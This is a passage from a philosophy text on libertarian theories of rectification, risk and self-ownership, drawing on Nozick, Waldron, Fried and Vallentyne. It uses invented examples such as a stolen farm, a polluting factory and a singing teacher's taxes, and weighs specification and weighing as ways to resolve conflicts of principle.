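Nozick does not work out his principle of rectification. He accepts that until someone determines what it requires in a particular society, no one can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments there, unless rectification clearly could not justify the scheme. He suggests a possible rule of thumb, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The rule assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that the worst-off group is the most likely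 to contain victims of serious injustice or their descendants. This is in effect Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick has just spent much of a chapter attacking. He says the example may be implausible, and that "socialism as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but he allows that past injustices might be so great that a more extensive state is necessary in the short run.

So a libertarian cannot determine from Nozick's principles alone whether a given country should have a minimal state or a welfare state. He also has to know the country's history, and even a complete record would not be enough, because rectification depends on what would have happened without the wrong. Suppose someone stole a family's farm in 1880, and the family's great-granddaughter now asks for compensation. Without the theft, she might have inherited the farm, now worth $500,000. Her grandfather might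 instead have sold it and invested the money well, leaving her $900,000, or gambled the money away, leaving her nothing. An award of $500,000 could therefore be exactly right, too small, or a windfall at someone else's expense.

In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that such questions may have no answer. When an outcome depends on people's free choices, he doubts there is any fact about what they would have chosen in circumstances they never faced. He also asks why a prediction of someone's choice should bind others as a real choice would. If the grandfather had sold the farm, the sale would bind his descendants because he had agreed to it, but predicting that he would have sold it does not mean he agreed to sell.

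Someone who thinks that character and circumstances determine people's choices can reply that there is an answer, even if nobody can find it. Another response, which Nozick mentions earlier in his book, is to use the expected value. If the chances of keeping, selling and gambling away the farm were 60, 10 and 30 per cent, the award would be

0.6 × $500,000 + 0.1 × $900,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $390,000.

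A settlement of $390,000 may be fair, but the great-granddaughter would not have had that amount in any of the three histories. A judge who awarded her the most likely figure, $500,000, could claim to follow the principle just as faithfully. Choosing between the two figures requires a further rule for treating uncertain histories.

George Sher's *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (1981) raises a difficulty that would remain even if we knew what would have happened without the wrong. Suppose a law school discriminates against an applicant who would otherwise have become a rich lawyer. Sher thinks the applicant can't claim all the income he would have earned, because it would have come partly from years of study and work that he never did. As generations pass, more of what the descendants would have had depends on things that people would have done after the wrong, so their claim weakens. By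 this reasoning, the great-granddaughter has a weak claim to the $900,000, since much of it would have come from her grandfather's skill as an investor. Sher's limit is a principle about how much of that money she can claim, and it doesn't help establish what her grandfather would have done.

Waldron also describes a case in which an ordinary change in the facts ends an injustice. Two groups each have their own water hole, and members of one group start using the other's without permission. Then the intruders' own hole dries up in a drought. The owners of the remaining hole would now have to share it even if nobody had ever trespassed, much as Nozick's owner of the last water hole in the desert may not turn people away. So the intruders are now entitled to use the hole they had been trespassing on. Everyone in this case knows the relevant facts, and the verdict changes because of the drought.

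### How small a risk?

A right against bodily intrusion forbids a factory to poison its neighbours, but it is less clear whether it forbids fumes that will probably never hurt them. Suppose the rule permits a factory to expose each neighbour to a yearly risk of serious lung damage below 1 in 10,000. One toxicologist estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 1,000,000. The factory must stop if the first estimate is correct and may continue if the second is correct. The toxicologists agree on the right, the threshold and the baseline, and better evidence could show whose estimate is closer.

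Without the threshold, the right no longer settles the case, even if everyone accepts the estimate of 1 in 1,000,000. We could take the right to forbid any chance of an intrusion, which would close the factory and most roads. Or we could take it to forbid only actual intrusions, and then nobody could tell whether the factory was violating anyone's rights until a neighbour fell ill. Nozick asks how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm also violates someone's rights, and finds it hard to imagine a principled answer from the natural-rights tradition.

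He considers a cutoff that gets stricter as the harm gets worse. An act would violate someone's rights if

probability of harm × size of harm ≥ v,

where v is the same for all acts. But the tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so v cannot be more than a penny. If lung damage is as bad as losing $1,000,000 (an invented figure), any risk of 1 in 100,000,000 or more would then be a violation, and the optimistic toxicologist's estimate is a hundred times higher than that. The threshold of 1 in 10,000, on the other hand, lets the factory impose an expected loss of almost $100 on a neighbour from whom it may not steal a penny.

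Small risks also add up. A thousand factories that each impose a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, far below the threshold, together impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the threshold. Nozick thinks banning them all would be needlessly strict, but then someone has to choose which may operate, and no one in a state of nature has the authority to do that. He suggests that a society might permit mining and trains because they are valuable, while prohibiting a forced game of Russian roulette that is no more dangerous to bystanders. This may be sensible, but it relies on the value of trains, which is not part of a right against bodily intrusion.

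Nozick has no precise line, so he compares three ways of treating a risky act. People could prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if no one gets hurt. They could allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is injured, or if he compensates everyone exposed to the risk. If 10,000 neighbours each face a risk of 1 in 10,000, we should expect one injury. The factory would expect to pay $1,000,000 under either compensation scheme, whether to one injured neighbour or as $100 to each of the 10,000. The neighbours could also pool their $100 payments to insure themselves against illness.

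Nozick favours prohibiting acts that people fear even when they know they will be fully compensated. Someone might think a man lucky to collect $2,000 after breaking his arm in a fall. The same person would feel differently if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised him $2,000 if it happened. A small enough risk may cause no such fear, and compensation might then be enough.

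But a prohibition also burdens people who would never have hurt anyone. An epileptic might drive all his life without an accident, and a ban would leave him paying for taxis. Nozick proposes that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. He doesn't want this to cover a man who enjoys playing Russian roulette on others, so he considers limiting it to activities that nearly everyone engages in, such as driving. But he admits that playing Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of "having fun", which nearly everyone does, so the verdict on compensation depends on how one describes the act. He ends up asking whether the ban disadvantages someone compared with "the normal situation", which introduces another baseline.

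Pollution raises these problems for whole industries. Nozick concedes that forbidding all pollution would rule out too much. He would allow a polluting activity if the people who benefit from it would be willing to pay enough to compensate those it harms, and he thinks they should then actually pay. For example, airlines or airports might soundproof nearby houses and compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. He blames much pollution on the cost of enforcing property rights. A polluter who imposed a cost of 20 cents on every American in 1974 would have done more than $40 million of damage, but 20 cents is too little for any one person to sue over, so Nozick suggests group lawsuits.

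Peter Railton argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that natural property rights are a poor basis for such a moderate policy. If every crossing of a boundary without consent violates the owner's rights, nearly all industry has to stop, along with much of ordinary life. Some left-libertarians make exceptions for trivial or unlikely harms, but someone would still have to decide which harms are trivial or unlikely enough. Nozick's airport example supports Railton's point, because a comparison of costs and benefits decides whether the planes may fly, and a homeowner who would rather have quiet than money cannot refuse. Earlier in the same chapter, Nozick objects that if people may cross boundaries whenever they pay full compensation, the victim gets only the lowest price he would have accepted and the other side keeps all the gains. The airport's neighbours seem able to make the same complaint.

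### Facts and principles

The drought reverses a verdict because of facts that everyone knows. The disputes over the worst-off and the factory's fumes mostly concern unknown facts that research could in principle establish. None of these reversals shows a fault in the principles. If Waldron is right, the claim for the stolen farm is different, because the principle requires us to restore a position that no fact determines. The principle still rules out an award of $5 million and gives a clear verdict on a bicycle stolen yesterday, so it has content even if it doesn't settle the farm claim. The right against bodily intrusion is also incomplete, because even someone who knew the exact risk from the fumes would need a threshold to tell whether the right forbids them.

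In *Facts and Principles* (2003), Cohen argues that every principle that rests on facts ultimately rests on a principle that does not. Suppose someone thinks we should keep promises because other people can pursue their projects successfully only if we do. This fact supports keeping promises only if we should help people pursue their projects, and that principle does not depend on the fact. If it rests on some other fact, we can ask why that fact supports it. Cohen thinks these questions must eventually end with a principle the person would accept whatever the facts were.

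A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is not a principle of this kind, because anyone defending it would mention how useful factories are and what other risks people face. Nozick reports Charles Fried, a legal scholar, as suggesting that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends. Cohen would ask why this gain justifies the risk. One answer is that a risk is acceptable if everyone exposed to it gains more from the general permission than they lose. This principle does not depend on any toxicologist's estimate, but whether a given threshold satisfies it does depend on the facts. Nozick also points out that children who die from such risks get no comparable benefit.

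David Miller replies to Cohen in *Political Philosophy for Earthlings* (2008) that a fact can support a principle by being a condition under which the principle makes sense, without any deeper principle to connect them. For example, "leave enough and as good for others" would be pointless in a world where everyone could have anything by wishing for it. We can accept the rule in our world without having a principle for the other. Cohen could answer that "if things are scarce, leave enough and as good" is true in both worlds. That seems right, but the longer rule gives us no more guidance than the shorter one.

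Even if Cohen is right, his conclusion is about how people justify principles, and a principle that doesn't depend on facts can still be hard to apply. Someone could hold the principle "Put victims where they would have been without the wrong" whatever the facts are, and the great-granddaughter would still not know how much to ask for.

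## Does self-ownership have a definite content?

Libertarians say the factory's neighbours have a right against bodily intrusion because people own their bodies. Left and right libertarians both accept self-ownership but disagree about taxes, inheritance and who may own land. Perhaps each camp combines self-ownership with a different principle. Or perhaps the word "own" is so vague that people can use it to support almost any policy, and their disagreements come from the fourth input to a verdict, the reading of the words.

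The American legal scholar Barbara Fried defends the second explanation in *Left-Libertarianism: A Review Essay* (2004), a review of an anthology edited by the left-libertarians Vallentyne and Steiner. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka replied in 2005, and Fried answered them the same year.

### Scarlett's rendering plant

As Fried sets it out, the libertarian case against redistributive taxation is that people own their bodies, so they own their labour, so they own what their labour produces, and a government that taxes it is stealing. In Steiner's example, someone who makes a bench with his own labour, tools and timber must own the bench. Fried thinks the argument relies on a pun on the word "own", because we can't tell whether owning a body has anything to do with owning a bench until someone says what an owner is entitled to do.

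Lawyers who followed Hohfeld divided ownership into separate rights, much as he had separated the meanings of the word "right". Suppose A owns an estate called Tara and gives B the right to live there during A's lifetime, C the right to farm it, D the right to mine it, E the right to cross it and F the right to inherit it. A still owns Tara in name, but he has given away nearly everything that made it worth having. So we cannot tell which rights A has just from knowing that he owns Tara. Fried admits that some rights may be essential to ownership, but expects it to be hard to say which.

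She also argues that every right an owner has is a burden on someone else. Suppose Scarlett owns a piece of land, Tara, and has an absolute right to run a meat-rendering plant there. Her neighbours then cannot stop her, even if the smell makes their land worthless. If they have a right to clean air instead, Scarlett loses a use of her land. The economist Ronald Coase attributed such problems to the conflicting wishes of both sides, since the smell is a problem only because Scarlett wants the plant and the neighbours dislike the smell. The traditional rule that people should use their property so as not to harm others cannot settle this dispute, because the plant damages the neighbours' interests and a ban damages Scarlett's. We can count only one of these as harm if we have already decided whose interest matters more.

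Fried finds the same difficulty with bodies. Cohen wrote that a person's right to use his fist stops at the tip of someone else's nose. But the fist might graze the nose by accident in a crowded street, or the person might be hitting back. Someone might blow smoke in another person's face, or imitate her voice in a commercial. Most people have firm views about at least some of these cases, but Fried doubts that the concept of self-ownership helped them form those views.

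She accepts that all libertarians think self-ownership rules out a short list of acts, such as torturing people, enslaving them, or taking someone's eye to give to a blind person. But almost everyone else condemns these acts too. She finds no agreement on taxation. Right-libertarians think people may keep all they earn, apart perhaps from a modest tax to pay for a minimal state. Cohen agreed that redistributive taxation makes people part-owners of one another, and gave up self-ownership to keep equality. Several left-libertarians, including Vallentyne, think self-ownership is compatible with taxing away all of a person's earnings. Otsuka protects only goods that people make without any help and for their own use, such as clothes woven from their own hair.

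One of these writers, John Christman, accepts a tax on what people earn but rejects a tax on what they could earn, because the second pushes talented people into well-paid jobs. Suppose a woman could earn $200,000 as a surgeon or $50,000 as a teacher (invented figures). A 40 per cent income tax costs her $80,000 as a surgeon and $20,000 as a teacher. A 40 per cent tax on earning capacity costs her $80,000 in either job, so she can't afford to teach. The difference is real, but it affects only people who would rather not take their best-paid job. As Fried points out, the two taxes have the same effect on those who work full-time at that job anyway. The income tax also influences how much people work and which jobs they choose. Fried argues that we have to decide which kinds of freedom at work matter most before we can say which of these influences is objectionable, and that this decision then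 determines what "self-ownership" means.

### The hammer and the car

Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, accept that ownership is a bundle of separable rights. But they think "full ownership" picks out a fairly specific bundle:

- control rights over how anyone uses the thing
- rights to compensation from people who use it without permission
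- enforcement rights, to prevent violations and to extract the compensation owed
- rights to transfer these rights by sale, rental, gift or loan
- immunity to losing any of these rights without consent

They define full self-ownership as the logically strongest set of such rights that someone can have over herself while another person has the same kind of rights over everything else in the world. One set is logically stronger than another if it contains every right in the other set and at least one more. (In a footnote they add that the other owner must let her occupy the space she is in, since otherwise she would be trespassing, and would lose some of her rights, just by being somewhere.)

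Suppose one woman owns a hammer and another owns a car. If owning the hammer gave the first woman a liberty to swing it wherever she liked, this would conflict with the second woman's claim that nobody smash her car. On the left-libertarians' account it gives her much less than that. It means that she needs nobody's permission to use the hammer as such. Smashing the car also uses the car, so for that she needs its owner's permission. In general,

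an act is permitted only if, for every owned thing it uses, the agent owns that thing or has its owner's permission.

"Use" here covers every physical effect on a thing, including effects that nobody foresaw. With this rule, nobody has to weigh the fist against the nose, and one person's control rights never conflict with another's. (Steiner requires more generally that rights never conflict.)

Mazor and Vallentyne (2018) answer Fried with a different example in *Libertarianism, Left and Right*. A man late for an appointment starts to jog among people who are walking, which creates a small risk that his hand will hit someone. They take Fried to imply that full self-ownership gives no definite answer about whether he may jog. They reply that it forbids him to jog, because each walker has a claim against even small risks of contact.

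The rule also answers most of Fried's own cases. It forbids blowing smoke in someone's face or grazing her nose without her consent, because both acts use her body. It forbids the rendering plant if its particles reach the neighbours' lungs or land they fully own. It seems to allow imitating a voice in a commercial, because that involves no contact with the person imitated. But Vallentyne notes that some ways of using a person may be mainly mental, and leaves them aside.

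So self-ownership does have content. But Fried's objection about whose interest counts survives, because the definition only works if we consider ownership rights alone. Vallentyne and colleagues acknowledge this, and grant that counting all possible rights would lead to radical indeterminacy. In a rival bundle, everyone has a liberty to let smells drift off their land, and nobody has a claim against other people's smells. Everyone could hold these rights at once. By the test of logical strength, this bundle is no weaker than theirs, since each contains a right that the other lacks. They exclude it by defining ownership to include a claim against all physical contact and a liberty that stops at contact with other people's things. There may be good reasons to prefer their bundle, but choosing it favours the neighbours over Scarlett. It also gives her no complaint against a competitor who takes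 all her customers, because he touches nothing she owns, even though he may harm her more than a smell harms the neighbours.

### Punches and stone chips

Even among ownership rights, no single set is the strongest. Strengthening everyone's rights to compensation and enforcement weakens everyone's immunity to loss, because people who violate someone's rights then stand to lose more of their own. Mazor and Vallentyne illustrate this with someone who is about to be punched. One version of full self-ownership lets her kill her attacker, another lets her do nothing to him, and a third lets her respond in proportion to the threat. All three fit the definition. The definition excludes some versions, such as one that makes both victims' rights and immunities weak, because that set could be made stronger. Full self-ownership is therefore underdetermined here, though not radically indeterminate.

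Vallentyne and colleagues stress that this gap arises only when someone has used another person's property without consent, but much of the law of crime and damages deals with such cases. Even Nozick's minimal state exists largely to prevent and punish violations, so two believers in full self-ownership could both support such a state and still disagree about most of the sentences its courts should pass.

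Full self-ownership often forbids too much in the cases it does settle. Suppose someone putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards, where it lightly flicks another person's hand. On the strict definition, he has violated her self-ownership. Railton raised the same problem for industry. Mazor and Vallentyne acknowledge that it extends even to a careful walk to the grocery store, because the walk adds some risk of bumping into someone.

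The 2005 reply therefore introduces a looser kind of self-ownership. It agrees with the strict kind except perhaps when at least one of these conditions holds:

- the act has only a very small probability of causing an incursion on someone's body
- any incursion would do only trivial harm
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm
- the act has enormous benefits for others, such as avoiding a social catastrophe

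The definition gives no verdict when even one of the conditions holds, so it leaves more cases undecided than the stone chip example suggests. A factory that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of serious lung damage meets the first condition, however bad the damage would be. Pricking a sleeping man's finger for a drop of blood meets the second if the harm is trivial, even though the act is deliberate and certain to touch him. A libertarian can still forbid the pinprick, but he needs a reason other than loose self-ownership.

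One option is to make people's protection depend on how much they mind an infringement. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* objects that people who mind less would then have weaker protection, which makes their liberties "hostage to empirical fortune". Self-ownership was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid this dependence.

Brennan and van der Vossen (2017), in *The Myths of the Self-Ownership Thesis*, think critics make too much of trivial incursions. If one man's tyres fling a small stone against another's parked car, nobody concludes that the second man doesn't own his car, because car ownership was never meant to protect him from that. They are right that ownership can survive exceptions, but their chapter leaves open where the exceptions stop. In a closing discussion question, they contrast shining a flashlight on a house for two seconds with shining a floodlight on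 a bedroom window for an hour at midnight, and ask at what point in between the light becomes a violation, and why.

Vallentyne has taken different positions on how strict self-ownership is. The 2005 reply leaves open whether someone may slightly injure one person to avert a catastrophe. In his 2012 chapter, he defends rights without exceptions, so injuring someone slightly is unjust even if it saves millions of lives. He finds this hard to accept, but suggests that reasonable and decent people would sometimes act unjustly and would then owe the victim compensation. In 2018, Mazor and Vallentyne suggest that libertarians settle for "near-full" self-ownership, which allows trivial incursions. They say this requires an account of what counts as trivial, but they do not provide one. The exceptionless version therefore gives definite verdicts, but few people could live by it, and the more livable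 versions are less definite.

### The singing teacher's taxes

These gaps do not explain why left- and right-libertarians disagree about taxation, which Fried treats as the main dispute between them. Vallentyne and colleagues explain the disagreement by a second principle, an egalitarian one about natural resources. They say this principle is independent of self-ownership because self-ownership is compatible with many unequal ways of owning resources. Mazor and Vallentyne remark that full self-ownership by itself doesn't even guarantee anyone the right to breathe air.

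Suppose a singing teacher earns $100 for a lesson. Full self-ownership entitles her to everything her students will pay, but she also uses land and air, and what she owes for these depends on who owns them. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Rule for natural resources | What she may owe out of the $100 |
|---|---|
| Whoever claims them first owns them, and she claimed hers first | $0 |
| Everyone has an equal share and pays for any excess, here worth $5 | $5 |
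| Society owns them and may charge whatever she would pay | Up to $100 |

Fried attributes reasoning like that in the last row to Vallentyne and the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The teacher can't earn anything without land and air, so an owner of all natural resources could charge her almost everything she earns. Fried calls this a strained reading of equal shares, because it charges talented people more than others for the same resources. In his 2012 chapter, however, Vallentyne asks people to pay only the competitive value of what they take beyond a fair share. The teacher fully owns herself under all three rules, so self-ownership alone permits a tax of nothing, $5, or nearly everything.

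Leaving open who owns the land is not a flaw in self-ownership if it was never supposed to settle that question. But Fried was attacking the claim that a particular system of property follows from self-ownership. The left-libertarians deny that all of them made this claim, and they agree with her that it is false. Their concession also counts against right-libertarians who infer from self-ownership alone that taxation is theft. *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson* (Vallentyne 2013) makes the same point about liberty. Radical left- and right-libertarian systems are both compatible with maximum equal negative liberty, so supporters of either system need further arguments for it.

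Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between a person and a natural resource. Steiner counts inherited genetic information as a natural resource, which lets him argue for compensating people who have less of it. Fried objects that if talents are shared assets, and so is the habit of hard work, as another left-libertarian suggests, it is hard to see what is left for people to own. She calls left-libertarianism "liberal egalitarianism in drag". Vallentyne and colleagues reply that some of them are proud to be liberal egalitarians, and that their view is still distinctive because it starts from rights over unowned resources and so applies across borders.

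In her rejoinder, *Left-libertarianism, once more*, Fried (2005) maintained that self-ownership is indeterminate and that left-libertarianism thinly disguises more familiar egalitarian views. In *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, Arneson (2010) objected that self-ownership and equal ownership of the world are harder to combine than Otsuka admitted.

### What the core settles

Fried says that libertarians agree only about cases that are easy for everyone. But the definition Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka give in reply to her also settles some questions people disagree about.

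| Act or policy | Strict self-ownership | Loose self-ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Taking someone's kidney by force to save one patient | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Jailing an adult for selling a kidney | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Dragging a bystander to a puddle to save a drowning child | Forbidden | Open, if the harm to the bystander is trivial |
| Killing someone who is about to throw a punch | Open | Open |
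| Running a factory with a one-in-a-million risk to neighbours | Forbidden | Open |
| Taxing the singing teacher | Depends on who owns natural resources | Depends on who owns natural resources |

Many non-libertarians would ban kidney sales and force the bystander to help. Full self-ownership also allows people to sell themselves into slavery, which Vallentyne accepts and compares to joining the military. Some other libertarians reject this implication, but the definition is clear, so they are defending something less than full self-ownership. The concept must have content, since it has implications that embarrass its supporters.

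Still, the disputes Fried cares about most are mainly in the lower half of the table. A voter who wants to know how heavily to tax incomes, how much pollution to allow or how severely to punish assault will learn little from full self-ownership until she has decided who owns natural resources, which risks are acceptable and how far enforcement may go.

### Premise or conclusion?

Some defenders of libertarianism no longer expect the concept of self-ownership to settle such questions. Brennan and van der Vossen point out that Nozick uses the term "self-ownership" only once in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. They read self-ownership as the conclusion of his arguments, not their premise. On their account, it combines liberties to use one's body with claims against interference, and more of one means less of the other. Nearly all liberals accept some mixture of the two but disagree about which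 is best. They conclude that the concept can do "almost no work" in resolving disputes among liberals.

This is close to Fried's view and quite far from the examples of the hammer and the car, which involved no trade-offs. Other libertarians have also made concessions. Feser, whom Vallentyne lists among the radical right-libertarians, came to think that self-ownership is less determinate than its defenders suppose. *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited*, a defence of Nozick against Fried, answers the charge that ownership is indeterminate by giving up the search for an essential concept of ownership.

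If self-ownership is a conclusion, other arguments have to support it, and these can depend on a baseline. Brennan and van der Vossen discuss an argument by Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, who deny that people are entitled to their pre-tax income. Murphy and Nagel measure what someone gains from government by comparing her earnings with what she would have in a state of nature. For someone who earns $300,000, nearly all of it is gain. Brennan and van der Vossen apply the same comparison to time. If people would live to 25 at best without government and can now expect to reach 85, they owe government 60 years of life, so the state could make them work for it. Murphy and Nagel would reject this conclusion because they think some liberties are at the core of the self and a right to untaxed income is not. The dispute is then about which liberties matter most, and the comparison with a state of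 nature does not settle it.

Other libertarians derive people's rights from an agreement that everyone would find advantageous. Fried (2011), in *The Unwritten Theory of Justice*, points out that whether an agreement benefits someone depends on what she would have without it. Suppose a rich person now has 80 and a poor person 20, and a proposed tax would leave each with 50.

| If they fail to agree | Rich person | Poor person | Does the tax benefit both? |
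|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what she has now | 80 | 20 | No |
| They stop cooperating altogether | 12 | 10 | Yes |

These invented figures show why Fried thinks some ways of setting up the bargain would move libertarians much closer to Rawls's position. A libertarian could insist on the first row by arguing that the rich person is entitled to her 80, but that entitlement is one of the things the agreement was supposed to establish.

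## Ways of narrowing the range of verdicts

The rich person and the poor person could not use their agreement to decide where the bargaining should start. Similarly, principles that allow several verdicts usually need something outside them to select one. The medical ethicist Beauchamp writes that people who resolve conflicts of principle frequently appeal to an external principle, a procedure or an authority, or weigh the principles or make them more specific. Precedent is one kind of authority. After *Harris*, it fixed the baseline for other judges but gave them no reason to think that baseline was right. People who use the methods below also want a reason for the answer they reach.

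### Rights that everyone can exercise together

Hillel Steiner requires rights to be compossible, which means that everyone can exercise all of their rights together without conflict. One reason someone might want this, according to *A Review of Hillel Steiner’s An Essay on Rights*, is that rights will conflict as often as interests do if "right" is just another word for an interest. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* compares rights to rights of way on the road. Drivers get home sooner if a rule settles in advance who goes first than if they stop at every junction to debate whose journey matters more. The rule would be useless if it gave two drivers priority at the same junction at the same moment.

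Suppose Ann wants to graze sheep on a field and Ben wants to grow wheat there. If each has a right to use the whole field as they please, they can't both exercise that right, so their rights are not compossible. If the field is instead divided into ten strips, each belonging to either Ann or Ben, Ann can graze all of her strips whatever Ben does with his. The conflict disappears because they don't share control of any strip.

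If each of the ten strips can go to Ann, to Ben, or to both with full control, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements. The compossibility test rules out the 58,025 in which both have full control of at least one strip, leaving 2¹⁰ = 1,024. These include the arrangement in which Ann owns all ten strips and Ben owns none, and the reverse. Steiner narrows the choice with a second premise, that people have equal fundamental rights. If this means five strips each, 252 arrangements remain, and Ann and Ben will still care which one they get if some of the strips are stony. Right-libertarians also believe in equal rights, but they don't infer that everyone should get five strips.

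Compossibility therefore has the same weakness as maximum equal negative liberty, which Vallentyne admits both left- and right-libertarian systems can satisfy. He imagines a woman who gives her husband the buildings on her land outright, but gives him the land on condition that he pays each of two adult children a third of its competitive rent every year. A right-libertarian has no objection, since she owned the land and could attach conditions to it. Left-libertarians think something like this condition applies to all natural resources. The children's claims are consistent with the husband's ownership, so a right-libertarian can't dismiss left-libertarian rights as incoherent and has to argue instead that nobody is owed the payment.

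Compossibility doesn't settle the baseline of the Lockean proviso either. In *Eric Mack's Response to Peter Vallentyne*, Mack lists the baseline among several features of the proviso that Lockeans still debate, along with the justification for having one at all. In the peanut farm case, either the farmer may plant and his neighbour has no claim against him, or she has a claim and he may not plant. Each arrangement is free of conflict. Similarly, Mack and Vallentyne agree that a starving person may take someone else's loaf, so the owner's right cannot include a claim that she leave it alone. But a harsher theory that gave the owner that claim and let her starve would be just as compossible.

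The test may let even more sets of rights pass than Steiner thinks. He holds that rights are compossible only if the actions they protect do not physically overlap. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) objects that people can sometimes perform overlapping actions together. For example, Ben could have a right to graze six sheep on a strip of land while Ann has a right to walk across it, and both could use it on the same afternoon.

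### Adding clauses to a principle

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people resolve conflicts by making their principles more specific. Furlan sets out Richardson's conditions in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. A specification must add substantive clauses about, for example, who should act, when, how or toward whom. The clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and whatever satisfies the specified norm must also satisfy the original. For example, "respect people's autonomy" might become "respect competent patients' autonomy by following the instructions they left for a time when they can no longer decide".

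*Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation* retells a case of Richardson's in which the parents of a severely malformed newborn sincerely wish to let the child die by withholding food and fluids. Richardson identifies three relevant norms: we should generally respect parents' reasonable choices about their children, avoid killing innocent persons, and act in the best interest of people entrusted to our care. The table gives two invented specifications of each norm.

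| Norm | First specification | Second specification |
|---|---|---|
| Respect parents' reasonable choices | Follow their choices about all care, including food: **withhold** | Follow their choices about care the child can live without: **no verdict here** |
| Do not kill innocent persons | Do not kill them by a positive act: **no verdict here** | Do not kill them by an act or by withholding food: **feed** |
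| Act in the best interest of people in our care | Spare them a short life of suffering: **withhold** | Keep them alive: **feed** |

Two doctors could both accept "respect parents' reasonable choices" and specify it in these incompatible ways. Richardson proposes a coherence standard for choosing between them, under which a specification is better if it makes a person's norms fit together and support one another. This rules out four of the eight ways to choose one specification from each row, because in those four one norm requires the doctors to feed the child while another requires them to withhold food. The other four combinations are consistent, but two require feeding and two require withholding. Looking also for mutual support might favour taking all three specifications from the same column, but the columns also give opposite verdicts.

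Richardson can reply that coherence covers everything a doctor believes, including her views on adults who refuse food and on switching off ventilators. That may settle the matter for that doctor, but a colleague with other convictions could reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying principles always involves appealing to what is good or bad for people, and therefore needs a theory of the good. This is certainly true of the third row, where the doctors must decide whether a short and painful life is better than none.

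Richardson's condition about satisfying the original norm doesn't help the doctors either. Someone who thinks withholding food is killing will say the first specification of the second norm permits something the original forbids, while someone who disagrees will say it forbids exactly what the original did. They can't tell whether the condition holds until they agree on what "kill" meant in the original norm.

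The same difficulty affects "leave no one worse off". The peanut farm is permissible if we add "than if nobody owned anything", but forbidden if we add "than if the appropriator had never existed". Both clauses are relevant and substantive. Specification lets people state their baseline, but they still need an argument for choosing it, such as Spafford's argument from responsibility.

Furlan thinks supporters of specification have not yet given a fully successful way to compare rival specifications. He also doubts that a finite set of clauses can capture morality. He quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that even a carefully written code of virtue would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Richardson can accept this if he only wants norms specific enough for a particular context. A hospital, for example, can write a useful rule about advance instructions without foreseeing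 every patient it will treat.

### Weighing rights and ranking values

A third method keeps the principles general and gives them weights. This requires what Brink calls contributory rights, which other considerations can outweigh. Compossible rights, by contrast, are resultant, because each already includes the exceptions that keep it from conflicting with the others. The cabin case gives Brink a reason to keep contributory rights. If the owner's right never covered emergencies, the hunters breached nothing, and it is hard to see why they owe her an apology. If her right did cover emergencies but the right to life outweighed it, her right still explains why they owe her one.

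American courts assign weights by choosing how closely to examine a law. Under rational basis review, a law stands if it pursues a legitimate interest in a reasonable way. Under strict scrutiny, the interest must be compelling and the means the least restrictive possible. The Court named these standards only later, but Brink observes that the Justices in *Lochner* already differed in this way. The majority closely examined the limit on bakers' hours, while the dissent he describes deferred to the legislature. Strict scrutiny gives a right heavy but not absolute weight. In a study of federal cases that Brink cites, judges upheld 30 per cent of the laws they examined under it. Judges can also change the weights, as they did in the 1930s when they stopped giving liberty of contract special protection, though the words "due process" did not require them to.

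A threshold is more precise than a weight but can be harder to defend. Suppose someone may kill one innocent person to save 1,000 others, but not to save 999. Then saving one more person makes the killing permissible, although saving a million people instead of 1,000 doesn't affect whether it is permissible. Brink regards this as arbitrary, so he doubts that rights have exact thresholds.

Weighing also assumes that the competing considerations can be ranked. *Judging Without Scales* (Grant, 2014) discusses an English case in which judges denied this. After Ms Evans and her partner had begun IVF treatment, doctors removed her ovaries because of pre-cancerous tumours. The couple separated, and he withdrew his consent to her using the embryos, as the law allowed either of them to do before implantation. She argued that this violated her right to found a family, while he relied on his right to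 a private life. One appeal judge, Lord Justice Sedley, described these as "two entirely incommensurable things".

Ms Evans lost in the Court of Appeal and then in the European Court of Human Rights. According to Grant, neither court held that her partner's interests outweighed hers. The dissenting judges in the European Court thought that the two sets of interests could be weighed and that hers were weightier. The majority thought a clear rule about consent would avoid the arbitrariness of weighing such interests case by case. But a statute that made consent final once the embryos existed would have been just as clear, so the value of a clear rule doesn't explain why the rule should favour the partner.

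One might think that two claims must be equal if neither is stronger. The philosopher John Mackie denied this with the example of three brothers. Peter may be more like James in some ways and more like John in others, with no reason to give either set of resemblances more weight. That is different from a tie, because any small addition breaks a tie. If E and P are the strengths of the two claims in Ms Evans's case, and e is a small improvement to hers, then

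if E = P, then E + e > P.

Suppose her chance of a successful pregnancy rises from 20 to 25 per cent (invented figures). If neither claim was stronger before the rise, and hers is still not stronger after it, the two claims were not equal to begin with. Grant argues that even a large improvement may not make one option the only correct one. He thinks a judge may decide either way within a "range of reasonableness", although the judge's choice is in a sense arbitrary.

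### Fitting the baseline to considered judgments

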